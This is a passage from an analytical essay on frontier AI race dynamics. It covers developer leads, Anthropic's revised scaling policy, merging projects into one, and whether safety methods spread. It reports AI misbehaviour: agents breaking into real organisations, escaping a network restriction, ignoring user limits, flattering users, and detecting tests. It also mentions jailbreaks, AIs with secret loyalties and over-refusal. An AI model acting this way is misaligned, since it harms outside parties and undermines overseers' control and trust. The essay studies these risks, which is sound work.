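Release dates are also an imperfect guide to who is ahead. A company that tests a model for three months before releasing it looks three months slower than it is. Companies may also keep their best models private for commercial or safety reasons, and a model that helps its makers build the next one could give them a large advantage before its release. The index can't rule out a lead of that kind.

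A leading team has more room to be careful when its rivals are further behind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which it would have plausibly matched the best model of any kind. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model has to score higher outright. Epoch suspects the true gap is larger still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed companies hold some models back. Epoch also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

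A careful American company might therefore hope to spend several months on safety before a Chinese or open-weight model catches up. But its American rivals would overtake it long before then, unless they waited too. This is one reason some people want governments to merge the leading projects. OpenAI or Anthropic held the top spot in each of the six longest stretches, so two companies founded out of concern for safety have mostly been shortening each other's lead.

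Seven weeks is also short compared with serious safety work. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to measure how much its models help people with biological work. The company reports that more powerful models are available before such studies finish. A developer that waited for the results each time would lose first place during almost every study.

### What Anthropic changed about pausing

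For two and a half years, Anthropic had a written policy for what it would do if its safety work fell behind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model. The original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models became too capable for its safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

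The promise originally let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version widened this exception. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also argue for regulation to the American government.

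Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the language that implied a pause. Anthropic now keeps one list of what it will do regardless of what its rivals do, including keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moved the demanding security standard meant to stop governments from stealing its models to the second list. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals had weaker ones, but now starts from weaker commitments and will add stronger safeguards only if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead.

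The one-team strategy assumes that a careful company will use a lead to improve safety. Anthropic has said it would do so if the lead were clear, but a lead of 0.3 points or seven weeks is hardly clear. Under this policy, the company might spend years at or near the front without ever having to take the stronger measures.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds turned out to be vague. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Some of the safeguards at higher levels were also more than any one company could put in place alone. Anthropic cites a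 RAND report that concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

Anthropic's main argument in the policy is that the total risk from all developers matters most to society. Anthropic writes that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while the rest went on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic kept this passage in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, and added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

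The argument is sound up to a point, and supporters use the same one for backing a careful team in the first place. But it sets no obvious limit on risk. A company that believes the world is safer with it in the lead can justify almost any risk that keeps it there, as long as its rivals would take a slightly bigger one. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is compromising its principles for the common good or just doing what its investors want.

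Karnofsky, who had moved to Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. But he conceded that it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". That impression benefited Anthropic while it lasted because it helped people who worried about AI feel comfortable working there. Zvi complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient and was now relying on arguments that seemed reasonable to itself.

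Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, disliked the change at first but came to accept most of it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. In their view, the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They believed that if Anthropic had kept the promise and then used the exception, it would have been similarly tempted to claim that it was adding little to the overall risk. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do.

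Williams and Freund also pointed out that a pause would have been a costly and therefore believable signal that the danger was serious, and might have moved governments to act. A report that concludes the risk is too high but justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. They also worried that some of the eleven other companies that had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's would now weaken theirs without offering anything in return.

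In return, Anthropic offers mostly information. Every three to six months it will publish a report on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. It will also publish a list of safety goals and grade its own progress on them. In April 2026 it announced that it had met two of these goals. One was to launch ambitious research projects on security, which is much easier than completing them. Independent experts have to review the risk reports only in narrow circumstances, so for now Anthropic does most of the assessment itself.

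### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic paused some of its work within months of dropping its promise to pause. At the end of July 2026, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

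OpenAI had a more serious incident that month, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September another agent got past a network restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI then announced a much broader pause, covering training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

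OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had set, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

These decisions are evidence that companies can be cautious even in a very close race. The companies lost time by pausing, and no written commitment forced Anthropic to act as it did. A two-week pause is more than a quarter of the typical stay at the top of Epoch's index. But the companies stopped after their systems had attacked other people's computers, when the police, customers and politicians all had reasons to take an interest. The one-team strategy needs a developer that will stop before anything has gone wrong, because of a worrying test result that outsiders may never see. Of these cases, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes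 closest to that, though it followed a summer of bad publicity. OpenAI's open-ended pause will be better evidence if rivals pull clearly ahead and OpenAI still waits until the safeguards are ready before restarting.

Companies that were not founded to focus on safety have also held back. According to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026), Zuckerberg said in September that Meta, which Alexander had used four years earlier as his example of the careless rival, had delayed a model for safety and security reasons. But he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

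## Merging projects into one, and who would control it

A government could stop American AI companies from overtaking one another by merging the leading projects, or by letting one continue and closing the rest. The surviving project could then use the country's whole lead over foreign rivals to work on safety. This is the strongest form of backing one team, and its supporters have to trust a government as well as a developer.

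### National, alliance and international projects

The usual model for a national project, run by one country, is again the Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. But *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, an opinion piece in Mint, points out that the American government started the bomb project, oversaw all of it and understood the science. An AGI project would begin with officials taking over work that private companies understand much better than they do.

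An alliance project would pool the work of friendly countries and shut out the rest. An international project would be open to many countries, perhaps including rivals. People often call this a "CERN for AI", after the laboratory near Geneva where European states built particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. But CERN never had a monopoly on particle physics, and the United States kept running its own accelerators. An AI laboratory that followed this model would leave other AI projects running.

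An international monopoly would be closer to the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous atomic work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it. Rendall and his co-authors expect proposals for a similar monopoly on advanced AI to meet some of the same obstacles.

The philosopher William MacAskill prefers a third model, Intelsat, which the United States and other countries founded in 1964 to build and own a global satellite communications system. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he proposes that a small group of democracies start the project as an alliance, with votes in proportion to their stakes. He thinks most of the benefit would come from a monopoly on developing AGI and from limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. He describes the note as work in progress on a line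 of research he doesn't currently plan to continue.

Intelsat shows that countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together, but its monopoly did not last. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, Intelsat faced competition from domestic systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and its members privatised it in 2001. A few years of monopoly might be enough for an AGI project, if it used them to solve the safety problem.

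*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes a way to share control without merging projects. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by a government, and investors around the world would own shares in the companies. This would be quicker to arrange than a treaty organisation, which matters if AGI is near, but several companies could still race each other.

### Racing at home and racing with China

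Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* in 2024. The paper compares one Western project with several, examining how merging them would affect racing, the concentration of power and information security. Most of its analysis assumes that the single project would work closely with the American government.

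Merging would remove most of the racing between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. In formal race models, having fewer competitors usually increases safety. But the benefit may be modest if the alternative is several well-regulated companies. Competition can also make companies safer, because they look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem more responsible, and have a reason to make safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

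The effect on racing with China is less clear. A country with a long lead can slow down and still stay ahead, so speeding up early could make it easier to go slowly later, when the systems are most dangerous. Pooling the West's computing power might build such a lead. Suppose American companies would reach AGI in 36 months and Chinese companies in 43, matching the seven-month gap that Epoch AI measured. If merging brings the American date forward to 30 months, the lead grows to 13 months.

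But China might respond by merging its own projects. If it also gains six months, the American lead returns to seven months, and both countries have six months less to learn how to build AGI safely. Forethought warns that merging could even slow the Americans through bureaucracy and a loss of innovation. If merging delays them by three months while China gains six, China finishes two months ahead.

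Even with a long lead, the project might not stop, because the politicians who had created it to beat China would find it hard to explain why it should. The Manhattan Project also continued after the German threat had gone.

### Who would hold the power

Forethought's main worry about a single project is that it would concentrate power. The project would have more resources than any of the companies it replaced, and few outsiders would have the expertise or the motive to expose its misconduct. The public might also lose access to the best systems, because a monopoly can keep its best products for itself, while competition forces companies to sell theirs soon and at a reasonable price. The project would also be closely tied to the government, so each would be less able to check the other.

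At worst, a small group could use the project to seize power permanently. It could keep the most capable AI to itself, or give the AI a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve everyone but really serves one person or group. Plotters have always needed soldiers and officials, and their ability to refuse has been a protection. An AGI that does most of the work of soldiers and officials would remove much of that protection.

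Good design could reduce the danger. For example, the project might only train and safety-test models, and let many private companies adapt and sell them. The government could also forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in media companies. Forethought doubts that such rules would hold once the project was powerful. A monopoly can't lose customers to a competitor, so it behaves well only while someone can force it to. OpenAI's board had the formal right to dismiss Sam Altman, but he was soon reinstated after it did so.

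An international project could give several governments a veto, which is the point of MacAskill's second condition. But a vote on a governing board would give members little control if all the data centres are in one country and its government seizes them. The members would need to divide the computers among their countries or give each country the ability to switch them off.

### Whether one project would be easier to protect

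Anyone who copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run the model. A merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money for each. It would also get government help, which it would probably need against the most capable state attackers, according to the RAND report that Anthropic cites.

On the other hand, foreign spies would try harder and sooner to break into a project that held all of the West's AGI research. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced. Forethought expects merging to be better at keeping weights from criminals and weaker states than from China, which is very skilled at stealing such secrets and would have a stronger motive than before. The Manhattan Project was highly secret, but one of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union,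 which closely copied it for its first bomb.

Forethought also argues that the government could protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves. A thief who steals the best closed model now gains only a few months, because open-weight models are only that far behind. If a leader's AI begins to improve itself much faster than its rivals' do, its weights will be worth far more.

### How confident Forethought is

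Forethought's best guess is that merging is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power. Forethought calls this very uncertain and labels the analysis a rough research note. It argues more firmly that nobody should be very confident that merging would be good. Its best guess could be wrong if, for instance, only a single project can be made secure, regulation fails to restrain several companies, or China lacks the chips to speed up.

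People who agree about what merging would do can still disagree about whether to merge, because the answer depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, a lower estimate than many people in the field give. Suppose merging cuts this risk by a third but raises the risk of permanent dictatorship by five percentage points, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the risk from misaligned AI starts at 9%, merging removes three points of risk and adds five, so it is a mistake. If it starts at 60%, merging removes twenty points, which justifies the added risk of dictatorship.

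Some supporters argue that a merger is inevitable, so governments should do it early and well. Forethought agrees that they should if it is inevitable, but doubts that it is. Training may become so expensive that only a few projects survive, but there could still be more than one. If AGI costs $100 billion to build and brings in $300 billion, two projects that split the revenue would each make a profit. Governments can also get involved without a merger, through contracts and partnerships, as they do with weapons makers.

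A runaway leader could still end up as the only project that matters. To prevent this, Forethought suggests that the leader might have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. This would force the leader to spread its models' capabilities along with whatever safety they had.

Forethought thinks the choice between one project and several matters less than whether the chosen arrangement is done well or badly. It therefore favours work that would help in either case, such as better security and ways to stop AIs from having secret loyalties. Much of this is knowledge that any developer could use, so a funder could pay for it without first deciding whether to support a merger.

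### The objection from secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a separate objection in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). If a project develops AGI in secret, very few people can judge its safety case, the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Most of the world's safety researchers would be outside the project, unable to see the safety case or point out its mistakes.

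Suppose a safety case has one fatal flaw, and each expert who reads it has a 5% chance of noticing. If the experts judge independently, ten would find the flaw about 40% of the time, and a hundred would find it more than 99% of the time. People who have built a system together tend to share assumptions, and their careers may depend on its success, so ten insiders would probably find the flaw less than 40% of the time.

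The Manhattan Project's physicists judged among themselves whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and they got it right. But they could calculate the answer from a well-understood theory, while AI developers have no comparable way to calculate whether a system will try to deceive them.

The objection applies to any closed project, including a private company that hides its best models. But a merged project would have stronger reasons for secrecy, because the government would have created it to stay ahead of China and protect the weights. The Hugging Face break-in became public partly because the victim was another company. A classified project could keep a similar failure inside its own network secret for months.

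A project could keep its weights and training methods secret but publish its test results and let outside experts with security clearance read the full safety case. This would help, although officials would choose the experts and could stop inviting the ones who objected.

### A coalition of democracies

Some people want democracies to gain a lead together without necessarily merging their companies. In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI by "scaling quickly" and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that joined. Amodei hoped that the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the same bargain.

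Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, attacked this plan in *The Hopium Wars*. He expected China to respond by racing too, and both sides to cut corners on safety. In an ordinary arms race, the winner ends up better off than the loser. Tegmark called this one a suicide race because he thinks people will probably learn to build AGI before they learn to control it, so both sides lose if either finishes. He challenged his opponents to publish a plan for controlling AGI.

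Tegmark also argued that a company with such a plan would have no good reason to hide it, because if it lost the race it would want the winner's AGI to be under control. This is a strong argument for sharing safety theory, even for someone who opposes the coalition. A company might still hide the plan if sharing it would also reveal how to build a more capable system.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known defence of a lead a few months before Tegmark's post. Rendall and colleagues quote his argument that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" because the United States could "cash in" part of it to get safety right. Washington could then use its strong position to negotiate an international safety regime.

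Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner assumes too much. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then either accept American terms or lose a conflict with losses the Americans could accept. The American government would also have to care enough about safety to use its lead that way, and they doubt that the Trump administration does. They add that an American monopoly might help a dictator inside the United States. These objections make a lead a poor substitute for an agreement reached before anyone has superintelligence, though they don't show that a lead is useless.

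The coalition's military advantage may also be smaller than its supporters hope. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection edited by RAND and Perry World House, James Fearon argues that AGI would not allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. Karl Mueller, another contributor, notes that leaders act on what they believe. If China's leaders thought that AGI was about to disarm them, they might attack even if Fearon was right.

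In the same collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about speed. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the uncertain one before AGI, when each country has to guess what the others can do, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it makes developers careless. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but countries that are racing have strong reasons to hide their progress.

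One commenter on Tegmark's post thought the real disagreement was whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Suppose the two risks are independent, and racing raises the risk of losing control from 10% to 20% but cuts the risk of permanent authoritarianism from 60% to 30%. The chance of avoiding both then rises from 36% to 56%, and racing looks sensible. If racing instead raises the first risk from 40% to 80% and cuts the second from 10% to 5%, the chance of avoiding both falls from 54% to 19%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people who fear China more than misaligned AI can favour a race that Tegmark would oppose.

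Tegmark proposes instead to develop "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that help with particular goals, and to hold AGI back until its makers can prove it safe. He compares this with aviation, where regulators require a jet engine to have fewer than one failure per million hours. Nobody can yet produce such a figure for AGI, so his plan would amount to a long pause, which he accepts. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt safety standards out of self-interest and then press other countries to follow.

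### What governments have done

So far, the United States has kept its AI companies separate. The White House compared its Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, with the Manhattan Project. But the programme uses AI to speed up scientific research and doesn't merge AI companies. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) reports that several leading developers have committed $2.4 billion in computing power to the mission.

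On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a White House accord on risk assessments, outside reviews and internal checks. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that signing was voluntary and that the accord seems to have no legal force. The accord is closer to spreading safety practices than to merging projects, because several competitors agreed to adopt the same practices.

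Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high", which sounds more like preparing to race than planning to use a lead to work on safety. Some people outside government want much more state control, including the journalist Spencer Ackerman, who called for nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026).

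The government already has a good deal of control without owning anything. In June 2026 it used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 over cybersecurity concerns. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, writes that this also cut off allied countries, and that the administration had not seriously considered the effect on them. Any ally that joined an American-led project would have to ask what would prevent this from happening again.

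China's position is less clear. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization to coordinate rules and cooperation between countries, not to build AGI itself. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and they note that the United States has loosened its controls on advanced chips, which would be odd in an all-out race. This is useful evidence about public policy but weak evidence about secret work, since the Manhattan Project was also hidden from most people. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could persuade China to start one. Trump said in September 2026 that he did not want to work with China's president, Xi Jinping, on governing AI.

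Rendall and his co-authors think joint safety research might succeed even if other agreements fail, because it would make the first country to build superintelligence more likely to know how to align it. Two countries could do this research without sharing a laboratory or trusting each other with their best models. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND and Perry World House collection, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards for distinguishing military from civilian AI. Companies would have a commercial reason to join, since outsiders could lose access to valuable markets.

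European countries have agreed to create a joint laboratory for frontier models, partly to rely less on American and Chinese companies. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory will start with more than €1 billion in public and private money and should open in the second quarter of 2027. Safe Superintelligence had raised more than twice as much by April 2025 and does not yet lead the field. Governments can pool money for frontier AI, as this agreement shows, but the laboratory will add a developer without closing any existing ones.

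## Whether other developers can and will use shared safety theory

A team that never takes the lead can still help prevent a catastrophe if whoever builds AGI first uses the team's safety theory. Supporters of dissemination are counting on this. They assume that the group with the best theory is unlikely to build AGI first, that other developers can build the theory into their own systems, and that those developers will accept the sacrifices that safety requires.

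### Who has the theory and who finishes first

Turchin and colleagues treat the first premise as a matter of probability. If ten teams are equally fast, and skill at safety doesn't affect a team's speed, the team with the best theory has a one-in-ten chance of finishing first. The odds are probably better now than in 2019, because the companies near the front employ many of the leading safety researchers. But even a company with a one-in-three chance of finishing first will probably lose, and different companies keep taking the lead on Epoch AI's index.

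The theory has to reach other people. Turchin and colleagues think a tool that could align any AI with any goal would be very easy to sell, because it would protect buyers from their own AI and save them the cost of inventing a method. A seller could also adapt the tool to each customer and train their staff, which might achieve more than "just publishing a PDF with explanations". But a customer could use the tool to align an AI with a selfish or dangerous goal.

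Some theories would be hard to spread. If following a theory means programming the first AGI to take over the world, governments may treat that AGI as a cyberweapon, and Turchin and colleagues warn that this could prevent anyone from circulating the theory openly. A theory for general use has to be one that people would be content for their rivals to follow.

Theory also spreads when people change jobs. Turchin and colleagues want to attract the best minds to safety research partly because some of them will come from leading AI teams, join such teams later or have friends there. Dario Amodei, for example, was arguing with MIRI about safety theory years before he co-founded Anthropic.

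### The conversation of October 2013

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three people who had doubts about MIRI's strategy: Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Amodei, a post-doctoral researcher in biophysics there. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements once all five were happy with it.

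In Open Philanthropy's edited transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should mainly plan to build its own Friendly AI or produce "public goods", results that any developer could use. Yudkowsky replied that he had "never held out much hope" for approaching an AGI project that was about to destroy the world and handing it results to make its AI safe. He didn't insist that MIRI build the AI itself, but he said that whoever did would need, from the ground up, far more concern for safety than any existing project had.

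Muehlhauser compared designing safe AGI to designing autopilot software, where engineers choose a different design from the start because they need guarantees about how the software will behave. He expected the fastest route to AGI to be "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which would be nothing like a system designed for safety.

Steinhardt thought that the more technical work researchers do on safety, the later in development someone can add it. Building safety in from the start needs the least technical work but much more outreach. Suppose a method works only if a developer adopts it five years before finishing. Its inventors then have to find and persuade every serious project five years early, including projects that nobody has heard of yet. If they improve the method until a developer can add it in the last six months, they only have to persuade the few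 projects that are about to finish.

Yudkowsky accepted that a Friendly AI could contain parts that other people had built without thinking about safety. If a program searches for mathematical proofs and the rest of the system checks them, it hardly matters how the program found them. He was much more pessimistic about adding a safe design on top of a finished system. An error in the part that controls how the system rewrites itself could permanently change the system's goals, and testing might not reveal the error.

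Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that can make people happy only by making them smile. It passes ten thousand tests, then becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly and covers the world in smiley faces. Steinhardt and Amodei found this kind of failure implausible because they thought an AI with such a crude idea of happiness would understand the world too poorly to become that powerful. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness perfectly well, but its programmers would have misunderstood its goal. Amodei suggested that being safe and working properly might go together. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI has to work to be safe, but said that an unsafe AI could work too.

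Karnofsky thought the problem was far too hard for a small team that Yudkowsky had personally trained. He thought it needed to become an academic field like string theory, with researchers using better AI tools. Yudkowsky said he would like this plan more if he could picture how everyone could know how to build a Friendly AI when nobody had known how to build an AGI five years before. This is a serious difficulty for spreading safety theory widely, because if a safe AGI is an ordinary AGI with extra work, people will be able to build the unsafe version first, and they will need to learn the theory before they build it.

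Karnofsky and Amodei also disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether developers would care. According to MIRI, they thought it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety issues and do something useful, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard. Amodei pointed out that NASA takes asteroids seriously. Yudkowsky replied that asteroids are much easier to understand.

### What the methods now in use suggest

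Steinhardt mentioned research in which a program watches someone drive and infers what the driver wants. He expected companies to pay for more of this work because they would want AI to pursue goals too complicated to write down. Yudkowsky asked who was working on getting an AI's basic goals right. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky predicted that this would still be true in thirty years.

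Something close to it took four. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, Amodei among them, jointly published a way to teach an AI a goal by asking people to compare its attempts. Developers now apply versions of this method to language models, usually in this order:

1. They train a model to predict huge amounts of text, without much attention to what it will want or refuse to do.
2. They show people pairs of answers from the model and ask which is better.
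3. They train a second model to give each answer a score r, so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). If A scores two points more than B, the model expects people to choose A about 88% of the time.
4. They adjust the first model so that its answers score highly.

All the safety work comes after the initial training, when the developer already has a powerful system. When OpenAI did this work on GPT-3, the extra training took about 2% as much computing as the initial training. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with the extra training to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model, so the safety work also improved the product.

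So far, Steinhardt has been right that developers can add a good deal of safety late in development. They have built more or less the kluge that Muehlhauser expected and then trained it to behave better.

But some of what Yudkowsky feared has happened on a small scale. A model trained to please its judges may learn to flatter them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, even though the update had done well in OpenAI's tests. This was a mild form of the smiley-face problem, and OpenAI fixed it within days because users noticed. Models have also begun to distinguish tests from ordinary use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Safety measures that a developer adds late can also be easy to remove. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 for less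 than $200.

Other developers can clearly use the safety theory that exists today, but no one has tested any method on the kind of superintelligence Yudkowsky was talking about, one that rewrites itself. OpenAI could not get GPT-6.1 Astra to stay reliably within its users' limits, although it had access to every published method and many of its own. Whether other developers could use the theory that AGI will need depends on what that theory requires. It will spread easily if it is another kind of training that comes at the end, but if it requires a different design from the beginning, developers would have to throw away years of work to adopt it.

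### What developers adopt and what they put off

Training on human preferences spread to nearly every developer, including the Chinese ones, because customers like models that do what they ask. Other safety measures don't benefit the customer. In early 2025, for example, Anthropic described filters that block questions about making weapons. The filters added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model and made it refuse slightly more harmless requests, so someone who uses the model to write emails helps pay for the extra computing without benefiting from it.

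Even so, such measures can spread. Anthropic switched on its stronger protections against biological misuse in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that a new model would help an amateur make a weapon. Two months later, OpenAI applied similar protections to its ChatGPT agent. By then OpenAI could not rule out the same risk from its own product, which probably influenced it more than Anthropic's example did.

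Written policies have spread further. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within a year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, a number that later rose to twenty, promised to publish policies stating which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published a policy, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI. That is a respectable result for a practice that did not exist three years earlier, although Anthropic has since dropped the implied promise to pause that made its policy famous.

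The quality of these policies is much less impressive. SaferAI, a French non-profit, compared all twelve with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored them between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria. A company that adopted every good practice found in any of the twelve would have scored 52%. All the policies are public, so any company could do this. The companies evidently lack the will to adopt good practices more than the knowledge of them, and publishing more practices will do little to change that.

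Governments can make developers somewhat more willing to use shared safety theory. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that the European Union's AI Act raises the minimum standard for everyone by requiring developers of the riskiest general models to test them, reduce the risks and report on them. In September 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. Laws like these help a careful company by making its rivals pay some of the same costs. But a company can meet a requirement to publish a framework by publishing a weak one.

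### From paper to practice

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that Tegmark leads, asked a panel of experts to grade eight companies on what they do as well as what they promise. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba got grades in the D range. None of the eight got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is at least as capable as people.

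The institute wants a ban on superintelligence, so it was unlikely to rate any plan for building it highly. The panel also relied heavily on what companies publish, which favours companies that publish a lot. But the gap between the top three and the rest matters for dissemination, because the top three produce most of the industry's safety research and the rest could use it for free.

Some rivals have at least tested each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each did this with its own internal safety tests and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much too willing to help with plainly harmful requests, while o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. OpenAI found that Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure, which kept them from making things up but made them less useful. Each company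 learned something about its models that its own tests might have missed.

Felstead points out that both companies tested models already on sale, which is a weakness because a warning is more useful before release. The exchange was also fragile. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to its models, alleging that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms of service, but said that access for safety tests would continue.

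Chinese companies have also made safety commitments. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a national industry alliance's commitments on safety testing, security and openness about their models. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a full framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, much like those Western developers had begun publishing less than two years earlier.

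Practice seems to have lagged behind. In September 2025, American government testers reported that one of DeepSeek's models obeyed 94% of plainly malicious requests when they used a common trick to get around its safety training, compared with 8% for the American models they tested. The testers work for a government that wants American AI to win, but a difference that large is unlikely to come from bias alone. Their results are now a year old.

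Many of the safety measures that closed companies use do not work for developers of open-weight models. A company that runs its own model can filter questions, watch for suspicious customers and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this, so it has to find dangers before release.

In August 2025, before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, its researchers retrained the larger model to be as harmful as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a criminal might. They concluded that even then it fell short of the level that OpenAI considers high risk. Any open-weight developer could copy this test. However, a developer that ran it honestly might learn that it should not release its model, and withholding the model would be very expensive for a company whose business depends on releasing them.

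### Whether companies warned one another

Anthropic's three breaches in 2026 happened in misconfigured tests, where models that should have been attacking a simulation could reach the real internet. A warning about this would have taken little effort to share, and every company that runs such tests could have used it.

Anthropic and OpenAI also had a way to pass it on, since both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members agreed in March 2025 to share information about safety. As Felstead notes, the Forum has published very few details of this arrangement, so outsiders can't tell whether any member privately warned the others.

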